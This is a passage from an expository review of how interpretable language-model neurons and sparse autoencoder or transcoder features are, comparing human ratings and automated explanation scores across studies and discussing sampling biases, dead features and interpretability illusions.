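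### The four case-study features

Bricken and colleagues' hand-picked features for Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew could not score much higher on the rubric than the typical feature, because the median interval was already within two points of the maximum.

The bigger difference is that the researchers checked the four features more thoroughly than those in the random sample, which they only scored with the rubric. They compared each of the four with a program's estimates and with features in a second model, and looked for a neuron that responded to the same text. The neuron that correlated best with the base64 feature also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

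Even these four features are imperfect. The Hebrew feature fires weakly on some other languages, and the correlation between its activation and the program's estimate is only 0.55. For base64 the correlation is 0.38, which the researchers attribute mostly to the base64 program, because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature in the dictionary. All but two of the disagreements they examined between the DNA feature and its program were DNA that the program had failed to recognise.

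A low correlation can therefore come from a poor description of a good feature. Someone who reads a few texts per interval could also misdescribe a good feature and wrongly reject it, or could miss exceptions that a program would find. The random sample is good evidence that the typical feature looks clear to a careful reader, but weaker evidence that it would do as well as the Arabic or DNA feature under the same scrutiny.

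### Yes, maybe or no

Later studies mostly replaced the 14-point rubric with a simple question. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, asked raters whether a feature was interpretable: "yes", "maybe" or "no". They had designed a new kind of SAE, the Gated SAE, because the sparsity penalty also makes active features' values too small. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, so the penalty can discourage unnecessary features without shrinking the others.

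Five people rated 150 random features from five layers of Pythia-2.8B, and seven people rated 192 random features from four layers of Gemma-7B. The features came from SAEs trained on each layer's MLP output, attention output, and residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Half came from Gated SAEs and half from ordinary ones. The raters didn't know which design each feature came from, and they judged mainly by the highest activating examples.

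To compare the designs, the researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 features from "maybe" to "yes". The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060), and they concluded only that Gated features are at least comparable.

The advantage was much larger for MLP outputs, at 0.40, and close to zero for the other two. MLP outputs might benefit more, but checking several subgroups makes it more likely that one stands out by chance. There was also weak evidence that raters differed in how readily they said "yes", which is unsurprising given that Elhage and colleagues' judges disagreed too. Such differences affect the comparison less because each rater saw features of both kinds, but an overall share of "yes" answers would still depend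 on who the raters were.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used a larger sample and a newer model, Gemma 2 9B. It compared Gated SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The 81 dictionaries came from three layers, and some were very sparse while others used many more features at once. Five people each rated one feature from every dictionary, for a total of 405 ratings.

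These raters saw examples from the full range of activations and decided whether each feature was "mostly monosemantic". The three designs got similar ratings, but with 135 features per design, a difference of five or even ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The result rules out a very large loss of interpretability from JumpReLU, which was the main concern, but not a modest loss.

### How much "maybe" matters

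How "maybe" ratings are counted can considerably change the share of features reported as interpretable. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) drew 50 random SAE features and 50 random transcoder features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, mixed them together, and judged each one from its top activating examples without knowing which kind it was.

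The judges rated 41 of the 50 transcoder features interpretable, eight possibly interpretable and one uninterpretable. For the SAE, the numbers were 38, eight and four. The share rated interpretable was 82% for the transcoder (95% interval 69% to 90%) and 76% for the SAE (63% to 86%). Including the possibly interpretable features raises both shares by 16 percentage points, to 98% and 92%.

The human-rated samples are too small to show whether transcoder features are more interpretable than sparse-autoencoder features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which appears to use language models as judges, finds that they are significantly more interpretable.

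There is a more interesting difference among the features that passed. The judges noted that 16 of the SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with only six of the transcoder features. A feature that fires on every occurrence of one word is easy to interpret, but it tells you little that you couldn't learn by reading the input. Without these features, the definite passes fall to 22 of 50 for the SAE (44%) and 35 of 50 for the transcoder (70%). This comparison is one I would treat as a lead rather than a finding in a larger dispute about the two methods, since

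 the judges recorded it as a side observation.

Dunefsky and colleagues also tried a harder task. They took randomly chosen transcoder features from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and tried to work out what each one does from its activations and its connections to other features, without reading any of the text that activated it. In the example they describe most fully, they guessed that a feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this. A correct prediction is much better evidence than a pattern someone notices after seeing the examples. But they chose which attempt to describe most fully, so we can't infer a success rate from it.

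### Attention layers

The clearest figures for the share of interpretable features come from attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs of three models. They drew 30 random live features from each of 14 SAEs, 420 in total, and two of the researchers rated them together.

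The raters saw each feature's top 20 examples, random examples from lower in its activation range, the tokens it promotes, and the earlier tokens that contributed to its activation. They describe their standard as relatively high. For instance, a feature might pass because all 20 top examples and the weaker ones showed a clear pattern. They still expected to pass some features that should fail and fail some that should pass, especially abstract features that are hard to recognise from examples.

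| Model and layer | Share of live features that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers together | 80% | 76–84% |
| GPT-2 Small, highest layers (0, 2 and 4) | 97% each | about 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, lowest layer (8) | 60% | 41–77% |
| GELU-2L, a two-layer model, layer 1 | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 66% | 47–83% |

The interval for all 12 layers uses the Wilson formula, and the other intervals are the researchers' own. In GPT-2 Small, 89% of the features in the first six layers passed, compared with 71% in the last six. With 180 features in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also examined the model's attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, and found mostly single words and simple grammar in the earliest layers and more complex concepts in the middle. Later features may therefore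 be less coherent or just harder for a person to recognise, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

The 66% for Gemma-2B comes from one layer, its interval includes 80%, and the researchers trained that SAE with a different method, so it is not evidence that features become less interpretable in larger models.

Kissane and colleagues' main case study is a feature that predicts "board". If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature fires on the second "black" because "board" followed the first. When they removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in prediction error came from places where "board" was the next token. The feature was very specific at high activations and less so at low ones, like the examples in Bricken and colleagues' paper.

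The researchers found 586 other features in the same dictionary, about 5% of its live features, that seem to do the same thing as this one for different tokens. An automatic test confirmed the behaviour in 450 of them. A large family like this can raise the share of features rated interpretable, because anyone who understands one member can easily recognise the rest.

The shares also leave out whatever the dictionaries fail to capture. Replacing GPT-2 Small's attention outputs with SAE reconstructions preserved between 76% and 99% of each layer's contribution to prediction. The equivalent figure for Bricken and colleagues' dictionary is 79%.

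### Features picked out by a circuit

Most of these studies did not rate the showcase features on the same scale as the random ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison by asking people to rate units of Pythia-70M for interpretability from 0 to 100. Some units were random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a particular task.

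One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject when a clause separates them, as in "the keys that the man lost are". The other was to classify short biographies by profession. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They saw the tokens and texts that activated each unit and the predictions that changed most when the unit was switched off.

| How the researchers chose the units | Mean rating, neurons | Mean rating, SAE features |
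|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random features scored 20 points higher than random neurons, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result. But the features that mattered most for biographies scored almost 29 points higher than random features, so in this study choosing features through a circuit made more difference than switching from neurons to features. Looking only at the biography circuit would give far too favourable an impression of the dictionary.

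Importance alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the neurons with the largest effects scored about the same as random ones. Features that help identify a profession may have obvious topics. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature's topic and overlooked its grammatical role, which could also have lowered the ratings for the verb features.

Like a median score, a mean rating doesn't determine what share of features pass a given threshold. If random features average 52.8, the share rated 50 or higher could be anywhere from about 6% to 100%. The lower figure is unlikely because it would require a few features with perfect ratings and the rest just below 50.

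### Dead and rare features

All these results depend on which features had a chance of selection. The table lists the exclusions that the researchers describe alongside their ratings.

| Study | Random units that people rated | Excluded before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 162 features and neurons | 168 dead features and 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million |
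| Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues | 342 features | None described |
| *Jumping Ahead* | 405 features | None described |
| Kissane and colleagues | 420 features | Features that didn't fire at least once in 100,000 inputs |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | 50 transcoder and 50 SAE features | None described |
| Marks and colleagues | A uniform sample of features, and random neurons | None described |

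Kissane and colleagues excluded features that were not live, but their figures can be used to estimate the interpretable share of their whole GELU-2L dictionary. The raters judged 25 of the 30 live features they examined (83%) to be interpretable. If 586 features are about 5% of the live ones, roughly 586 / 0.05 = 11,700 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are live, or 72%. If none of the excluded features are interpretable, the share for the whole dictionary is 0.83 × 0.72, or about 60%. Because the 5% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 54% to 66%, even before allowing for the small sample.

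The assumption that excluded features aren't interpretable is reasonable but not certain. Bricken and colleagues report anecdotally that almost none of their very rare features were interpretable, while almost all of the more common ones were. They suspect that the rare features are a by-product of training the SAE and don't reflect anything in the transformer. Still, a feature for an unusual language or a rare chemical name could fire very seldom and have a clear meaning, and a strict frequency cutoff would remove it along with the meaningless ones.

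Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work and found that more than half of his SAE's features fired very rarely. Nearly all of these rare features detected almost the same direction, which he couldn't interpret, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. Excluding them from the sample makes the dictionary look more interpretable than it would to someone trying to explain that input.

Excluding dead features affects the measured rate of interpretable features much more in some dictionaries than in others. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues list the percentage of live features for each of their SAEs. Among those trained on Gemma-7B's MLP outputs, nearly all the layer 20 dictionaries have at least 99.9% of their features alive, while the layer 27 dictionaries have between 3.5% and 6.1%. If people found 80% of the live features interpretable in both layers, interpretable features would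 make up about 80% of the whole dictionary in layer 20 and less than 5% in layer 27.

Studies also define "alive" differently. *Jumping Ahead* counts a feature as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in ten million. Marks and colleagues report that 12% to 45% of the features in their dictionaries were alive, but they checked a batch of just 512 tokens, and many of the other features probably fire regularly on other text.

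The share of live features rated interpretable is usually more useful for explaining what a model does with a text, because dead features never appear in the explanation. The share of the whole dictionary is more useful for judging how well an SAE uses its capacity or estimating how many interpretable features it contains. If 80% of live features pass, a dictionary of 131,072 features contains about 105,000 interpretable ones when all are alive, but only about 5,000 when 5% are alive.

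## Neurons and features scored by language models

Each human study of SAE features covers a few hundred units at most, while a single dictionary can contain millions. To assess more units, researchers ask language models to describe them and then test the descriptions. In these tests too, descriptions of random SAE features score higher than descriptions of random neurons, at least when the test covers the full range of activations. But each unit gets a score rather than a yes-or-no judgment, so the share of units counted as interpretable depends on the cutoff.

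### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on every token. They then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and asked for a short description. One description, quoted by The Decoder, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other excerpts. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

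Suppose that a neuron fires on the names of months and weakly on the names of seasons, and that GPT-4 describes it as "names of months". For one short (invented) text, the activations might be:

| | Rain | in | April | delayed | spring | planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation, a | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicted activation, p | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2 and the predictions average 1.5. The correlation is

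r = Σ(a − 2)(p − 1.5) / √(Σ(a − 2)² × Σ(p − 1.5)²) = 63 / √(66 × 67.5) ≈ 0.94.

Now suppose the neuron also responds to road tolls. In a second text, "The bridge toll doubled last week", it fires at 7 on "toll", but the predictions from the description are 0 for every word. The correlation across all 12 words falls to 0.74. The description covers only one of the two unrelated things this neuron responds to, yet the neuron would still pass a cutoff of 0.7, though not one of 0.8.

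Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for after rescaling. A score of 0.74 corresponds to 55%, and a score of 0.8 to 64%.

The score also depends on the test texts, which usually combine a unit's top activating examples with random ones. Bricken and colleagues note that a sparse feature doesn't fire on most random texts, so this mixture mainly tests whether a description can distinguish the feature's strongest activations from zero. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes a more demanding alternative, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the network runs. The score compares how much this disturbs the network with how much replacing the activations with their average does.

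### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, so their result has no sampling error. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. That is about 0.3% of the neurons. The "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly.

Human judges in the SoLU experiment rated about 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models as interpretable, roughly a hundred times the share that scored at least 0.8 with GPT-4. The models were different, but the criterion probably explains much of the gap. A human judge could pass a neuron if one rule covered most of its strongest activations. For a neuron to score 0.8, GPT-4 has to write a description of it and then use that description to predict accurately which tokens in other text activate the neuron and how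 strongly.

OpenAI also reports that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", while GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones. In the paper's credits, the researchers single out several neurons, including one for similes, one for breaks in a pattern and one they call the "don't stop" neuron. They found many of the less trivial neurons, such as those for similes, by comparing them with token-only baselines. This is a sensible way to find neurons that do more than respond to particular words, but it makes the examples unrepresentative even of the 1,000 high scorers.

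### Random features against random neurons

Bricken and colleagues used a similar procedure to compare the features and neurons of their one-layer model. They showed Claude 49 examples for each unit, drawn from all levels of activation, along with the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely to come next. Claude wrote a description and then predicted activations for 60 other examples of nine tokens each. If Claude predicted the same value everywhere, usually zero, the researchers scored the unit zero.

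Features scored significantly higher than neurons. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to predict whether a feature or neuron would promote particular next tokens. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also weighted the examples by how often they occur in ordinary text. Many features then scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Most features fire so rarely that nearly all the weight went to texts where they were inactive, and a description that wrongly predicted even a few activations lost most of its score. A cutoff that passed most features under the first weighting could therefore fail many under the second, even though the texts, units and descriptions were the same.

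In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored 150 features from each SAE dictionary and 150 directions from each of several alternatives, including the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical methods for finding directions in data. They worked mainly with the residual streams of two small Pythia models. SAE features had much higher average scores in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

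This is a weaker test of neurons than Bricken and colleagues' comparison, because there is no particular reason to expect a coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful. The smaller gap in later layers is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that later features may be more complex, or may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown.

Cunningham and colleagues list the descriptions and scores of the first five features in a layer 1 dictionary. The features are in arbitrary order, so these five are close to a small random sample.

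| GPT-4's description, shortened | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

Three of the five features pass with a cutoff of 0.3, two pass with 0.5, and none pass with OpenAI's cutoff of 0.8. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the pass rate at 0.5 runs from 12% to 77%.

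The highest individual score belongs to a description that names several apparently unrelated things, so a high score shows that a unit is predictable, not that it has a single meaning. The description "Legal terms and court cases" predicts activations poorly, even though it sounds like a clear feature. Someone who read only the descriptions would probably rank these features differently.

The paper's case studies look much cleaner. One feature fires mostly on apostrophes, and switching it off mainly reduces the probability of a following "s". But the case studies use a chart of activating tokens that works only for features with a small set of such tokens, so they cover only features that are unusually easy to describe.

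### The Golden Gate Bridge and the random hundred

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one and used the description to predict its activations on other text. The features scored significantly higher on average, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they inspected 50 of each themselves. They present the scores as distributions, with no cutoff for counting a feature or neuron as interpretable, so the result supports ranking features above neurons but doesn't give a base rate.

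They also used a simpler test, in which Claude 3 Opus rated how well a description matched the text that activated a unit, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating words). Random features were again significantly more specific than random neurons from the previous layer.

Scaling Monosemanticity opens with four example features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature, and all the texts that activated the features strongly were highly consistent with their descriptions. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were straightforward to interpret, partly to make the automatic ratings more reliable, so high ratings were close to guaranteed.

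The bridge and brain-science features come from the dictionary of 34 million features, while the random hundred apparently come from the dictionary of one million. The larger dictionary has far more dead features, and its live features could be either more or less interpretable on average than those of the smaller one. The random sample therefore doesn't show how typical the bridge feature is of its own dictionary.

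The rating test also doesn't check whether text that fits the description activates the feature, for either the chosen or the random features. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in various languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation every time.

### Picking out passages and tokens

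Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model uses the description to judge which of several short passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the unit.

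For example, suppose the description is "words related to the tight end position in American football". In detection, a passage about a tight end should get a yes and a passage about the months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a no. In fuzzing, a passage about a tight end should get a no if the marked word is "boss".

Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating passages. If the scoring model accepts 70 of the activating passages and rejects 82 of the non-activating ones, the score is 152 / 200 = 0.76. The score would be the same if the model accepted only 52 activating passages but rejected all the non-activating ones, in which case the description would be precise but would miss nearly half of the texts that activate the feature. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, whereas random predictions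 in simulation give a correlation of about zero, so scores from the two methods aren't on the same scale.

The researchers estimate that, with an open model as the judge, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. On 81 features that people had rated, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), while simulation and detection had correlations of about 0.6.

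The same description can score very differently under different methods. One feature, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily recognise a marked web address, but in simulation it had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature. Another feature, described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the verbs when they were marked, but the description was too vague to identify the right passages. With a pass mark of 0.8, both features would pass on fuzzing, but the first would fail on simulation and the second on detection.

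### From scores to shares

Paulo and colleagues compared several groups of units from two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and reported the median and quartiles of their scores. Each column of the table below gives the fuzzing score that a given share of units reach. For neurons, they counted only the 32 most active on each token, which produced more accurate descriptions than counting the 256 most active.

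| Units | 75% of units reach | 50% reach | 25% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dictionary of 131,000 features | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, dictionary of 16,000 features | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, neurons | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama, 262,000 residual-stream features | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama, 262,000 MLP features | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Llama, neurons | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Random descriptions | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

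The share of interpretable features in the larger Gemma dictionary is 75% at a cutoff of 0.67, 50% at 0.76 and 25% at 0.86, and none of these cutoffs is obviously wrong. But features score higher than neurons at all three quartiles for both models. For Llama, at least 75% of the residual-stream features and at most 25% of the neurons pass a cutoff of 0.70.

OpenAI's 0.8 cutoff for neurons would be far too strict for the simulation scores of features. In a smaller test of 100 features, the median simulation score was about 0.3, and three quarters of the features scored 0.32 or less. The same kind of description had a median fuzzing score of 0.76. Paulo and colleagues tested more varied texts than Bills and colleagues, which makes high correlations harder to reach. The 0.3% of GPT-2 XL neurons and the 50% of Gemma features are therefore not comparable, and they do not show that features are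 over 150 times as likely to be interpretable.

The "millions of features" in the title are the ones the researchers described. They compared methods on just over 500 features, still a large number by the standards of the human studies. Rare features are also a problem for automatic scoring. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in the larger Gemma dictionary fired no more than 200 times, and half of those never fired. Describing a feature takes 40 activating passages and scoring it takes another 100, so many of these can't be fully tested. If all the scored features came from the other 70%, the 50% that pass at 0.76 would be only 35% of the whole dictionary. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, far fewer features were inactive.

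Paulo and colleagues also show eight features from a sentence in an ordinary web text. They chose four words and randomly picked features that were strongly active on them, without considering the features' descriptions or scores. The eight fuzzing scores range from 0.56 to 0.88 with a median of about 0.73, close to the medians in the table. The clearest feature responds to feminine pronouns and other signs that a text is about a woman. One of the vaguest is described as responding to nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns. These eight features give a much more realistic impression of a dictionary than the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.

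### Is the describer to blame?

A low score can mean that a unit has no simple meaning, that the first model missed the meaning, or that the second misapplied a good description. In 2023, OpenAI found that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and that larger models wrote better ones than smaller models. Scores also rose when GPT-4 looked for possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions.

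Later researchers trained models specifically to write descriptions and to predict activations from them. They also generated several descriptions for each unit and kept the one that scored best. This can raise the score of a unit whose first description was poor, but the best score will be slightly too high unless researchers measure it again on new text.

Better describers of features seem to help less once they reach a certain level. For the features that Paulo and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person all wrote descriptions with median fuzzing scores of 0.75 or 0.76, while descriptions from a much smaller Llama model had a median of 0.70. The human descriptions did better on simulation, with a median score of 0.36 compared with 0.30 for Claude's. The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of describer. When the small Llama model judged the descriptions,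 the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

The examples given to the describing model can affect a feature's score more than the model's ability does. One Gemma feature responds to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and also to words like "buff" and "Buffy". A description based on the top examples mentioned only the first meaning and scored 0.80 on fuzzing, while one based on the whole activation range covered both and scored 0.95. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the top examples led to a clear description that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57. With a cutoff of 0.85, each feature passes with only one of its two descriptions.

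Interpreting some units requires testing them on new inputs rather than reading the same passages more carefully. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelt variable in Python. They tested it on the same mistake in other programming languages and in English prose, then on code that divided by zero or called a function with invalid input. The feature fired on the code errors but not on the English typo, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. A model that writes one description from a fixed set of passages can't run these tests, and might have described the feature as "typos in code".

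Other features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. When they scored descriptions of features' effects instead, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than those with high ones. Some features that fail a test on activating text would therefore pass a test on output.

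None of this accounts for the low scores for neurons, because in Paulo and colleagues' comparison the same models described and judged both neurons and features, and neurons scored much lower. The instructions may have contributed to the gap, since they require a short description and forbid lists of possible interpretations. A neuron with three clear but unrelated meanings will therefore score badly. That low score is reasonable if "interpretable" means having one meaning, but it doesn't show that nobody could understand the neuron.

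### Neurons in newer models

Recent studies disagree about how much less interpretable neurons are than SAE features. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports interpretability scores of about 0.6 for SAE features taken just after the MLP layers, around four times the scores for neurons. But it scored only neurons and features whose role in recalling facts passed a threshold, so its figures don't describe random samples of either.

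*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds each feature from a group of neurons that tend to act together, and finds that these features do about as well as SAE features on interpretability benchmarks. This makes neurons look more useful as building blocks, but doesn't show that single neurons are easy to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that work on new dictionary methods should always compare them with neurons, which recent work on circuits had often not done. It also concedes that automatic descriptions of neurons need to improve.

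In the most direct recent comparison, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested neurons and transcoder features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and its strongest positive and negative activations respond to almost unrelated directions in the input. They therefore treated each neuron as two units, since pooling the two signs could make two fairly clear units look like one polysemantic neuron.

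Their test measures how well a judge can tell one unit's activating texts from another's. With only the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With texts from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores did. This helps reconcile the result with the table above, because Paulo and colleagues also tested the whole range and found that neurons did much worse. Neurons therefore do about as well as features only on the strongest activations, which are the ones showcase figures usually display.

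Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of neurons, with closely matching input and output weights, which also complicates any comparison between neurons and learned features. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, these near-copies make up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest model, they make up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations. Sampling the smallest model's features in proportion to how often they fire would therefore pick a near-copy more than half the time, compared with about 6% of the time under uniform sampling.

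In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fires about a third as often as its neuron, and only on texts where the neuron also fires. So a transcoder may make a neuron look more interpretable partly by dropping its weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues found much less overlap in Claude 3 Sonnet, where 82% of the features they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. But they studied the residual stream halfway through the model, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski found the copies mainly in later layers and in a different kind of dictionary.

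Transcoders still have a clear advantage for very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, but the text that activated that neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The same figure for neurons rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer model that divides its MLP layers into many specialised parts and so has far more neurons.

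## Stricter tests and the share expected by chance

A unit usually passes because a judge finds a common theme in the texts that activate it most strongly. That theme may not describe how the unit responds to other text, so researchers have tested units on new inputs. A judge might also find themes in units that have learned nothing, so they have repeated the same tests on random sentences, random directions and networks with random weights.

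### One neuron, three themes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and online novels) for the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and took the 768 numbers that its final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. They treated each number as a neuron.

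Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking things like a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who used only one of these collections would probably have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the neuron.

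To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators ten sentences at a time and asked for any property shared by at least three of the sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. In the table below, a random direction is a random mixture of all 768 numbers.

| Sentences in the list | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
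|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a random neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The last row shows how often people find patterns by chance. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random lists, but a single annotator would have found one in about 33% (14% plus half of 38%). The chance rate could be even higher under Geva and colleagues' looser criterion and would be far lower under Elhage and colleagues' 80% rule.

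The neurons' 80% is well above chance, so their top examples do have something in common. But the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, and a neuron with a single meaning would have only one. They think this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection covers a narrow range of sentences. The top ten examples for any direction then tend to come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic.

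BERT's neurons also did no better than random directions, whereas rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its matches with labelled concepts. The two results are compatible because the BERT experiment used values from the model's final output, which, like the coordinates of a residual stream, are less likely to be meaningful on their own. The BERT experiment is therefore better evidence of the weakness of top examples than of the share of feed-forward neurons that are interpretable.

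Some directions in BERT did have a consistent meaning. The researchers split each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more common or steadily less common as activation rose in all four collections. Chance would produce almost no such pairs.

Using more varied text makes this kind of mistake less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token. It takes its examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and reports that each set of examples includes text from at least two of those datasets. It acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if it fires most strongly in only one kind of text.

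### False alarms and misses

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They counted about 1,700 neurons with an explanation score of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of these at random.

An accurate description should cover everything that activates the neuron and nothing else. To check for false alarms, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron fired. To check for misses, they searched a large body of text for strings that did activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and left out the rest.

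The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit those descriptions. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. In the printed examples, it fires on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These rates are still far better than chance. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines the two, was 0.56 for the real descriptions and 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. But if the 50% is an average over neurons, at most 56% of these top-scoring neurons can have a description that fits 90% or more of what activates them, because a larger group would push the average above 50% on its own.

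Huang and colleagues also show how a bad description can get a high explanation score. Suppose that GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to the years 2000 and 2001, but it fires only on "2000". The score comes from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the random five contains it is

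1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

More than 99% of the time, the description would get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years. Testing each year directly would expose the mistake.

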